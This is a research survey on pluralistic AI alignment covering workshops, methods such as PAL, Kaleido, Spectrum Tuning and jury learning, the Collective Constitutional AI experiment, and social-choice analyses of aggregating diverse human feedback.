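aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

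where aᵢ is the ideal point of person i, the p's are the k prototypes, and the w's are that person's weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The system learns the prototypes from everybody's choices. For a new user it then has to estimate only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than locating an ideal point from nothing.

A workshop on theory could accept the paper for its proof about how many comparisons the method needs, one on behaviour for its model of choice, and one on fine-tuning for the system's small size. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the system used 20 comparisons from a new user and was about as accurate for that user as for people it had trained on. This is limited evidence about values, because the dataset used an artificial disagreement between a majority that liked long summaries and a minority that liked short ones.

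Presenting the same work at several workshops can be useful, since a theorist and an HCI researcher are likely to find different faults in it. But adding up the seven programmes would count PAL, one project by four people, as seven papers. One example doesn't show how common this is, so there is no standard correction to apply. The archival papers at NLPerspectives are a better basis for counting, because authors normally cannot publish the same paper in two proceedings.

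### New workshops in 2026

Four further workshops announced first editions or new calls for 2026, all of them with "pluralistic" in their full titles.

| Workshop | Host conference | Main field of the host | Scheduled date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | CVPR | Computer vision | 3 June 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | HCOMP and Collective Intelligence | Crowdsourcing and group decisions | 27 September 2026 |
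| PANDORA | EMNLP | Language technology | Between 24 and 29 October 2026 |
| PlurVA-LLM | AACL | Language technology | 10 November 2026 (provisional) |

By 7 October 2026, the dates for MAPS and Sovereign AI had passed, and the other two workshops were still to come. The organisers' announcements predate the workshops, so they don't confirm that the first two took place. They also list no accepted papers.

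MAPS extended the subject from text to images and video. According to *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society* (2026), systems that generate or interpret images often default to Western perspectives and can misrepresent other cultures' practices or leave them out. The organisers invited papers of up to four pages and set up a competition in "translating" images between cultures. A system has to change a picture to suit a given culture, as advertisers and film-makers already do by hand. The organisers say that even the best systems rarely succeed.

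This is a narrower idea of pluralism than the roadmap's, at least in the competition. An image that suits "the target culture" may suit only some of its people, and Sorensen and colleagues saw the same risk of stereotyping in steerable models. PlurVA-LLM's *Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats values as varying by country in its competition, which covers China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Its call for papers is broader and includes philosophy, social science and the theory of pluralistic alignment. The organisers planned to hold the workshop in Hengqin, China.

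PANDORA comes closest to joining the perspectivist workshops with the alignment ones. Its *About the Workshop* (2026) begins by questioning the assumption that a task has one correct answer, as NLPerspectives did in 2022, but applies the objection to training language models on human feedback. The *Call for Papers* lists perspectivist NLP first and pluralistic alignment fifth among its thirteen topics. The organisers also wanted authors to consider when a system should settle on a consensus, decline to answer, or pass the decision to someone else. They invited short "Reflections & Provocations" as well as research papers, which lets philosophers and critics contribute without running an experiment.

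The Sovereign AI organisers were more concerned with control. In ACL's *The First Workshop on Sovereign AI for Collaborative and Pluralistic AI Ecosystems* (2026), they argued that communities should help decide what AI systems learn and which stories and values those systems pass on. A system could score well on every measure in the roadmap and still fall short of this standard if a distant company had made all the choices. The organisers accepted submissions ranging from two-page ideas to 6,000-word papers, and extended the deadline to 28 August, a month before the meeting.

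### More venues, with separate committees

At least one meeting took place in 2022, two in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025, and organisers scheduled eight for 2026. These counts include the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop but not the undated Pittsburgh meeting. There is less evidence that individual workshops grew. NLPerspectives is the only series with paper counts for several years, and its fifth edition had fewer papers than its third. Some of the increase in meetings may come from new labels, since a paper on cultural bias or annotator disagreement could have gone to an older workshop under another name.

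The spread across conferences is stronger evidence of wider interest than the paper counts, because the chairs of language, vision and HCI conferences are independent of the people who run NeurIPS and ICML and also included the subject. The spread also gave authors reviewers who knew their methods. For example, a vision researcher with a new way to adapt images could submit to MAPS without first persuading language model specialists that images mattered.

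Because the work was spread across several workshops, people working on similar problems could easily miss each other. The known committees shared few members, although authors moved between venues more freely. The *Full-Stack Alignment* poster at ICML in 2025 had 22 authors, including Levine from the moral philosophy workshop, Heitzig and Holliday from SC4AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had a paper in Vancouver and was later invited to speak in Seoul. Verena Rieser, a co-founder of NLPerspectives, co-authored another poster on the same programme, about cultural expectations of generated images.

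Several organisers saw a need for common ground but tried to create it separately. For 2026, the MAPS organisers wanted a shared vocabulary for culture and pluralism, the PANDORA organisers proposed a checklist for reporting on datasets and evaluations, and Shen and colleagues hoped to agree on a research agenda. They took these plans to a computer vision conference, a language conference and an HCI conference.

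## Groups that treat pluralism as a measurable property of a model

Several research groups treat pluralism as a property of a model that they can define, measure and try to increase. They argue that without a definition and a measurement, nobody can tell whether a model is pluralistic or whether a round of training made it less so.

How pluralistic a chatbot sounds is a poor guide to the range of values it covers. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues instructed models to reflect diverse values. The models often fell into a template ("on one hand, on the other") and did not reliably cover more values than before. Ordinary accuracy scores can also mislead. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues cite a toxic-comment task on which classifiers scored 0.95, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The score fell to 0.73 once the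 test took account of labels from people outside the majority.

Measuring a model's pluralism requires a standard to compare it against, which means deciding whose views count and which of them are reasonable. These groups have been much more precise about the measurement than about that decision.

### Value Kaleidoscope

The community adopted the definitions of a group that formed around Yejin Choi and Taylor Sorensen at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) started from value pluralism, the philosophical view that several values can be correct and still conflict. For example, someone considering lying to spare a friend's feelings has to weigh honesty against the friend's well-being. The team wanted a model that could list such considerations for any situation. Twelve of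 the team's thirteen members listed the University of Washington or the Allen Institute as an affiliation, and the other was John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford.

The ValuePrism dataset began with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgments. Filtering reduced these to 31,000. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, explained why each entry was relevant, and marked whether each entry supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. The dataset has 218,000 entries, about seven per situation.

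Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the data, with three people reviewing each entry. All three rated the entry good in 91% of cases, and all three agreed with its label of support or opposition in 87%. When the team asked what was missing, the crowdworkers offered a suggestion only 0.35% of the time. The team also recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds, targeting marginalised groups where it could, and asked whether they agreed with 683 entries from 100 situations. It found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups.

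These checks are better evidence about the entries GPT-4 wrote than about any it left out, because approving a list is easier than extending it. People who agree on the list can still disagree about what to do. For example, two people can both accept that honesty is relevant to a lie but disagree about whether to tell it. Groups may also differ even though the checks found no significant difference between them.

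The team used ValuePrism to train a much smaller model, Kaleido, starting from an open model with three billion parameters. Kaleido learned to name a value for a situation, judge whether a given value is relevant, judge whether it supports or opposes the action, and explain the connection. For the relevance task, the irrelevant examples were values that GPT-4 had written for other situations.

The system generates 100 candidates, discards those it rates irrelevant and removes near-duplicates. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", it lists efficiency in favour and safety against. It also lists law-abiding behaviour against, which looks like a mistake if the phrase means driving at the speed limit. In a comparison on 200 situations, crowdworkers preferred the lists from the three largest of the system's five versions to GPT-4's.

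Kaleido shows where values conflict but does not resolve the conflict. The team chose this deliberately to avoid taking a firm philosophical position. As a result, the considerations came from GPT-4, but there was no method for weighing them.

### The roadmap's experiment

Sorensen and colleagues presented the roadmap the following year. Eleven of its twelve authors listed Washington or the Allen Institute as an affiliation, and the twelfth, Jared Moore, was at Stanford. This time the group included no outside philosopher. They argued that a general-purpose model has to serve people with different goals, so a single average score cannot show how well it does. They also argued that variation between people is informative, and that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake.

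Their experiment tested whether alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, the match between a model's answers and a population's. Alignment training here means RLHF and other fine-tuning on human examples or ratings. They had a theoretical reason to expect a reduction, because a model trained to predict text does best by giving each answer about as often as the text does, and nothing in alignment training preserves those proportions.

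They compared six aligned models with the pretrained models from the same families. The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys, and from a 120-item personality questionnaire. For each multiple-choice question they took the probability the model gave to each option and compared it with the share of people who chose that option. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance:

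D(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), with M = ½(P + Q)

P is the model's distribution over the options, Q is the people's, and KL measures how badly one distribution predicts another. The distance is zero when P and Q match and grows as they differ more. The team averaged the results over five wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Japan: before → after | United States: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 |
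| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 |

The distance grew in 23 of 24 comparisons, all except GPT-3 on personality, when the remaining models, a third country (Germany) and the personality questionnaire are included. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the original models, so the team could not confirm that the two it tested were a before-and-after pair.

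The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26, so even the best pretrained model was further from either country than the countries were from each other, and alignment training made the match worse. Much of that decline may come from overconfidence. The aligned models put most of their probability on a few options, and a model that does so scores badly even when it favours the most popular answer. Sorensen and colleagues called the evidence initial and said that the role of this concentration of probability needed more study.

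### Does training swap one kind of pluralism for another?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) interpreted the narrowing more favourably in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. (This is Eunsol Choi of New York University, not Yejin Choi.) They asked whether aligned models lose useful answers or combine them into a single reply. They collected five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from a small Llama 2 model, both before and after alignment training.

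Answers became less diverse in wording after alignment. The average word-overlap similarity between two answers to the same controversial question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, but the aligned model's answers were also eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The pretrained model mostly took one side, while the aligned model mostly presented both. GPT-4 usually rated a pretrained answer unhelpful when it contained something the aligned answer lacked.

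Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment training moves a model from distributional to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Asked about the car-free streets, the pretrained model would argue for the plan in some runs and against it in others, while the aligned model would present both sides every time. The aligned model's answer helps a resident who asks once, but not someone simulating a survey of the city.

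The two teams agree that distributional pluralism falls but differ over what replaces it, partly because their tests could detect different things. A model answering a multiple-choice survey cannot present two sides, and sorting answers by stance does not check whether their proportions match a population. The roadmap also allowed that Overton pluralism might emerge from training if users prefer it, but raised the concern that people's taste for assertive answers would work against it.

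The evidence for a gain in Overton pluralism is the weaker of the two. An answer counted as "both" can still omit reasonable views when there are more than two, and it gets undeserved credit when only one view is reasonable. For example, one of the controversial questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a balanced answer to that question is a failure. Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have missed any perspective absent from both the aligned model and its pretrained version, because they could detect only what the aligned model had lost. They used two English datasets and models of up to seven billion parameters.

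Later work has strengthened the case that distributional pluralism falls after alignment. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on seven datasets. The aligned model was further from the target distribution than its pretrained version in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception was an artificial task about random draws. On the personality questionnaire, where GPT-3 had been an exception in 2024, the aligned model did worse in all three families. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot easily run the same comparison on leading commercial systems, because many companies restrict access to the pretrained versions.

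The claim about Overton pluralism has had a more mixed reception. In *POW* (2025), Azzopardi and Moshfeghi gave models tasks that draw out political positions indirectly. Most of the models appeared unable to express the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right, and the range of views varied by provider. Lake and colleagues measured something different, and a model can present both sides of a yes-or-no question without ever voicing some political outlooks. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that coverage of viewpoints has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so an even-handed tone is poor evidence that an answer covers the range of viewpoints.

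### Community models and Spectrum Tuning

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington and New York University tried to restore variety without retraining the large model. They trained six small "community" models, each on news or Reddit posts from the political left, centre or right. When a user asks a question, each small model writes a comment, and the system uses these comments differently depending on the form of pluralism.

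For an Overton answer, the large model summarises all six comments. For a steerable one, it picks the comment that best reflects the attribute the user named and writes its answer from that. For a distributional one, it reads each comment separately, produces a probability for every option each time, and the system takes a weighted average:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

Here dᵢ is the large model's distribution given community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. If the comment from the city-centre model led to 80% support for car-free streets and the comment from the suburban model led to 20%, equal weights would give the city's figure of 50%.

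The method needs only the large model's outputs and probabilities, so it can work with some commercial systems. In the team's tests, it raised coverage of values by 68.5% on average and brought answers closer to national surveys. But the large model still edited the community comments. Only about half of them were reflected in the final answer, and a third of the answer's sentences came from none of them.

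The survey gains were largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one might expect from mostly Western training texts. Adding a model trained on African cultural material reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The design's main attraction is that an operator can add a neglected community without rebuilding anything. The operator also decides which communities get a model and how much weight each receives. *Modular Pluralism* notes that hateful groups could also want representation, and leaves keeping out malicious models to those who apply the system.

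By the time Spectrum Tuning appeared in October 2025, the Washington group had spread across several institutions. Choi, who listed Washington and the Allen Institute on the 2024 roadmap, was at Stanford. Niloofar Mireshghallah had moved from Washington to Carnegie Mellon. Mitchell Gordon had moved earlier, from Stanford in 2022 to Washington and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by 2024. Sorensen, Liwei Jiang and Jillian Fisher were still at Washington, and none of the eight authors still listed the Allen Institute. These dates come from title pages, so each move may have happened earlier than the date given.

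Spectrum Tuning trains a model to match distributions, in place of the usual alignment training. The team assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of them records of one person's answers to a series of questions. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several of these answers in random order. The model has to predict every answer, and the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual answer.

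This penalty rewards honest uncertainty. Suppose a share q of people choose an option and the model gives it probability p. The average penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If the residents of a city split evenly over car-free streets, a model that says 50% pays 0.69 on average, and one that is 99% sure of either side pays 2.31. At the first answer the model knows only the description, so its best strategy is to reproduce the population's spread. Later on it has seen how this person answered other questions and can adjust. The same training therefore works toward distributional and steerable pluralism.

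The tuned models were closer to the target distribution than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 cases, about as close in 10 and further away in one. They also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with roughly half for the pretrained models. When the team asked for 100 answers to tasks with many correct answers, the tuned Gemma model gave 40.5 distinct valid answers on average, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary aligned version.

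The steerability tests help show where ordinary alignment training does damage. When given examples of how a person or source had answered, the aligned models were less accurate than the pretrained ones in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On general-capability tasks with settled answers, the aligned models were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. So aligned models could still learn from examples, but those examples did not easily override the models' prior expectations. The team suspects the cause is very strong prior expectations or too much training on tasks with one right answer, but left the question for later work.

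Models trained with Spectrum Tuning do worse than ordinary aligned models on standard capability tests and sometimes ignore instructions about length. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that being a good chatbot may conflict with matching a distribution, in which case a developer would need separate models for the two tasks. The method also covers only the populations in the datasets the team could collect, so it can't match the distribution of a group that no one has surveyed.

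### Stanford, Wisconsin and KAIST

Jury learning, from Stanford, is two years older than the roadmap and influenced it. It applies to classifiers, such as those that flag toxic comments. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. Whoever deploys the classifier chooses the makeup of a hypothetical jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly among four racial groups. The system draws annotators who fit that makeup, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with new draws, and takes the median of these averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

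Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for the test. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in a large existing dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters in practice, although eighteen moderators are too few to show what moderators in general would choose.

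The roadmap turned the idea into a proposed type of benchmark, in which each juror's rating counts separately and an explicit formula combines them. One parameter, α, sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied juror:

W = (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where uᵢ is juror i's rating. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose one answer gets ratings of 9, 9 and 1, and another gets 6, 6 and 5. The average favours the first answer, 6.3 to 5.7, and the lowest rating favours the second, 5 to 1. The formula makes the choice explicit without giving a reason to prefer either setting. Nor does jury learning settle who may pick the jurors. Gordon and colleagues argue that it is an advance in the hands of a "well-intentioned actor".

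In PAL, the Wisconsin method, Chen and colleagues objected to having a designer name the relevant groups or values in advance. They tried to find types of preference in people's choices instead, by learning ideal points and shared prototypes. The probability of a choice depends on which answer lies nearer to the person's ideal point:

P(person i prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = h(‖f(x₂) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(x₁) − f(aᵢ)‖²)

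x₁ and x₂ are the language model's internal representations of the answers, and aᵢ is the person's ideal point. The function f maps them into a space where distance reflects human judgment, and h turns the difference into a probability.

Training starts with random prototypes and random weights for each person. The system predicts a batch of choices, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts the map, the prototypes and the weights together. On a one-dimensional map with prototypes at 0 and 10, someone who is three-quarters the first type has an ideal point of 2.5 and prefers an answer at 1 to an answer at 6. Someone with the opposite mix has an ideal point of 7.5 and prefers the answer at 6, so a single reward score for both people would get one person's preference wrong.

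The designer has less control here, but still chooses how many prototypes to learn. The prototypes have no names, so nobody can ask the people behind one whether it represents them fairly. *PAL* argues that the rigid rubrics raters follow in existing preference datasets remove much of the disagreement before the method can find it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits PAL with building pluralism into a model's architecture, and raises the question of what aligning to "the people" means when their preferences differ. PAL can predict each person's choice, but a system that has to give everyone the same answer also needs a rule for choosing that answer.

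*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) describes how a team at KAIST in South Korea trained Janus, a model with seven billion parameters, to follow users' preferences written in the system message, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. This form of steerable pluralism doesn't require a list of groups or a record of past choices.

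Janus also did well on general tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbots' answers, its win rate was 9.8 percentage points above that of a Mistral model of the same size. That suggests a model can be made steerable without becoming less helpful in general, though Spectrum Tuning makes this trade-off look harder to avoid. But general tests favor answers that most people would like, so they show little about how faithfully Janus follows an unusual preference. Users may also have no say in the system message that steers Janus, since the developer writes it in most products.

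Multi-objective learning scores each goal separately and lets someone choose the weights afterwards. Suppose one version of a model scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights the second version scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, but if helpfulness counts three times as much as harmlessness, the first does, 0.78 to 0.65. Joel Jang and colleagues, including Yejin Choi, took this approach in 2023 with *Personalized Soups*, which merges the parameters of separately trained models to suit a user. *Modular Pluralism* points out that this requires access to a model's internals.

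As Chen and colleagues complained, someone has to name the goals before anyone can weigh them. Sorensen and colleagues concede a deeper objection. Many philosophers who accept value pluralism think that some values cannot be traded off on a common scale. If these philosophers are right, no set of weights is correct, and most of machine learning is incompatible with their view.

### Who decides what is reasonable

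Overton pluralism depends most directly on someone's judgment of what is reasonable. The roadmap suggests making that judgment by surveying a population, grouping similar answers, polling people on which answers are reasonable, and keeping those with enough support. It also allows restrictions from above, for instance on grounds of safety. It leaves open whom to poll and how much support is enough. If 3% of residents wanted a citywide ban on private cars, a 2% threshold would include their view and a 5% threshold would exclude it. Sorensen and colleagues say they did not set out to decide to whom or what a model should be aligned.

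In practice, researchers often used ValuePrism as the standard. Feng and colleagues measured coverage by the percentage of its values that a model's answer reflected. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, went further and trained models to score well against it. They removed duplicates from the dataset, added machine-written perspectives where a situation had fewer than five, and rewarded a model mainly for

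coverage = reference perspectives matched ÷ all reference perspectives

Each reference can be matched only once, so rewording the same point earns no extra reward. A second reward discourages repetition within an answer, and a smaller one enforces a fixed format. Training raised the average coverage score of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.6 to 46.7. The untrained model scored only 27.2 when explicitly prompted for several perspectives.

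Fu and colleagues call the references "human reference perspectives", but GPT-4 wrote the original list in 2023 and another language model helped extend it. People reviewed samples of the references. The score therefore measures how well a new model reproduces considerations that older models generated and crowdworkers approved. Fu and colleagues also report good results on a separate benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so the gains do not depend entirely on this list.

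Their reward also enforces only half of the roadmap's definition. The roadmap proposed checking answers for unreasonable views as well as reasonable ones. Fu and colleagues' coverage formula neither rewards nor penalizes a perspective outside the reference list, and the reward for avoiding repetition does not fall as long as that perspective differs from the others. A model could therefore match every reference, add a fringe claim about the car-free streets, and lose no points.

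## Groups that treat pluralism as a question of who decides

A better reward could close that gap, but somebody would still have to decide which claims count as fringe. Two groups of researchers think pluralism is really about this decision. One is made up of nonprofits and civic-technology organisations that run public-input processes, including the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit in San Francisco; the AI & Democracy Foundation, where Aviv Ovadya works; and Remesh, Andrew Konya's organisation, whose software hosts discussions among hundreds of people. The other is made up of social choice theorists, including Vincent Conitzer, Wesley Holliday, Jobst Heitzig and Ariel Procaccia.

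### Why representing people is not enough

Suppose a chatbot fully meets all three of the roadmap's standards when it discusses the car-free streets plan. Its developer can still make it refuse to discuss the plan in the month before a vote. Residents have no say in that decision, and the developer has no obligation to act on their views, even though it knows exactly what they are.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) draw on democratic theory in *Democratic AI is Possible* to argue that affected people should have a share in decisions about AI, because power over others needs a justification those others can accept, people have equal moral standing, and a large group may notice what a few insiders miss. They call a process democratic if it has "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage. A company that studies its users closely and then decides alone does not meet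 that definition.

Ovadya and colleagues accept letting each user choose for most decisions, which is roughly what steerable models offer. They think the case for deciding collectively is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting people. For example, a rule on how far chatbots may go in persuading voters affects people who never use one, while someone who sets a chatbot's tone mostly affects themselves.

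The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that alignment should look for principles people widely regard as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) takes from him the idea that people may accept a principle they dislike if the process for choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. The details of the process therefore matter a great deal, and the paper's experiment is the best-documented example of one.

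### Collective Constitutional AI

CIP ran the experiment with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a list of written principles, called the constitution, replaces much of the feedback from human raters. A model revises its own draft answers to fit principles from the list. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices train the reward model. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the experiment let members of the public write one.

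A survey company recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let the team balance the sample by race. The team screened out people who had neither read nor talked about generative AI, because pilots without this filter produced poor data. The filter excluded people who may be affected by AI but had not heard of it.

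**Statements and votes.** Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Those totals work out to about 38 votes per person, though the paper gives an average of 34. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so.

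**Grouping of opinion.** Polis places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. It found two, of 708 and 386 people. These figures add up to 92 more than the reported number of participants, so the exact split is uncertain. The team then scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

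A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one scores 0.57, although about 83% of all participants agree with it. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 85% support in both groups would narrowly miss it. The team set this cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, so that the training would be comparable.

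To turn the public's statements into a constitution, three people merged similar ones and reworded the results as instructions to a model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

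Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from head-to-head ratings | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, from head-to-head ratings | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on these tests. The difference in the last row was barely statistically significant, but the published table labels the row "harmfulness" while the text discusses harmlessness, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer contested questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model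 refused to answer.

In the OpinionQA survey comparison, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative than the standard one for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The team thinks this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. This counts as a loss if the goal is distributional pluralism. But people can have strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep quiet about its own, and a developer who only matched their opinions would not learn that.

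It is less clear how closely the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The participants' influence on the text is therefore much better documented than their influence on the model's behaviour.

### Whose agreement counted

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair, because the team multiplied the two groups' support so that the larger group could not outvote the smaller, and 386 people could in effect veto a statement. But the formula protects only the groups that the clustering finds. People who share a religion or a disability but are spread across both clusters get no veto. The team also chose not to break down the votes by demographic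 group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone.

The veto also limits pluralism by removing whatever divides the two groups, which leaves a constitution of principles that most participants share. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and took it as a hopeful sign of common ground. Some of that agreement probably arose because the principles were so general. Almost everyone can support honesty and kindness, and nobody had to say which should take priority when they conflict. The team acknowledges that it left such trade-offs to the model, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

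The organisers also made many choices that participants never saw, including the example statements, the moderation rules, the cutoff and the final wording. Huang and colleagues list these choices and have published the anonymised votes, so a critic can rerun the selection under a different rule. This is a useful safeguard, but the votes cannot show how participants would have answered questions they were never asked.

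### Three residents and no majority

Multiplying the groups' support is one of many voting rules. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers combine people's judgments whenever they train on them, and should choose the method deliberately. They expect this to produce fairer systems that have fewer blind spots and that more people would accept. The paper, whose twelve authors include Heitzig and Holliday, grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023.

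In a small example, three residents rate the options for the car-free streets from 0 to 10. The cyclist wants as few cars as possible. The wheelchair user wants exemptions and fears a broad ban. The delivery driver wants no change, but would rather have everyone banned than have competitors get exemptions.

| | Broad expansion | Expansion with exemptions | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10 | 7 | 3 |
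| Wheelchair user | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Delivery driver | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **Average** | **6.0** | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| **Median** | 6 | **7** | 4 |
| **Lowest rating** | 2 | 1 | **3** |

The cyclist and the driver prefer broad expansion to exemptions, the cyclist and the wheelchair user prefer exemptions to no change, and the wheelchair user and the driver prefer no change to broad expansion. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the city does, two of the three residents would have preferred something else. If the council holds two votes in a row, whoever sets the order can determine the winner.

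The same nine ratings produce three different winners, depending on the rule used to combine them. Broad expansion has the highest average, exemptions have the highest median, and no change wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. A developer who reports only the averages has therefore chosen a rule that decides the winner, even though the result looks like simple arithmetic. The average also assumes that the driver's 7 means as much as the cyclist's 7, which nobody has checked.

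Standard RLHF would hide the problem even more. It implicitly uses a Borda count, which gives each option three points, so the rewards come out equal, just as they would if all three residents were indifferent.

The difficulty remains with more voters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respected rules each pick a different winner. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, any method that always produces a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two must make one person a dictator. Social choice theorists mostly respond by giving up one of the conditions (usually the last) and comparing what they get in return.

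Some of the conditions matter more for chatbots than for elections. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A chatbot's candidate answers often include near-duplicates like these, and the Borda count handles them badly.

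Raters can also exaggerate. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the third rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to their real rating. The median is 6 either way, so a developer who expects raters to exaggerate has a reason to use the median.

Conitzer and colleagues propose using an explicit voting rule in training. Several people would rank the same answers, and the rule would merge their rankings before the reward model learned from them. In another version, which resembles jury learning, the developer would combine predicted ratings for a representative sample of the public. The system could simulate a vote every time a user asked a question.

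The simulated version costs less, but it weakens the case for procedure. A simulated voter cannot object to the question, change their mind after hearing an argument, or refuse to take part. A developer who relies on one is back to measuring people's views, and if the prediction is wrong, a real person loses their vote without knowing it.

The theorists can tell a developer which properties each rule has, but not which properties matter most. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey of the field, credits this work with identifying conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties. It also cautions that classical social choice misses distinctive features of alignment from human feedback. The survey describes alignment partly as the search for fair principles for incorporating people's diverse values, which again raises the question of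 who should search for those principles.

### How many people is enough?

A thousand people may seem too few to speak for a country, let alone for everyone who uses a chatbot. The contributed talk at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop in Vancouver bears directly on this objection. Tianyi Qiu of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper behind it, *Representative Social Choice*. He treats public input as a sample of pairs, each consisting of one person and one issue, and asks when a choice that suits the sample will also suit the population. For yes-or-no issues, he shows that it very probably will if the number of pairs n satisfies

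n ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

Here ε is the tolerable error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, c is a constant, and V measures how flexible the set of possible outcomes is. A developer choosing between two finished models needs few votes. One who can shape a model's behaviour on thousands of separate issues needs many more, because such a model can easily be fitted to chance features of a small sample. Halving the error takes at least four times as many votes.

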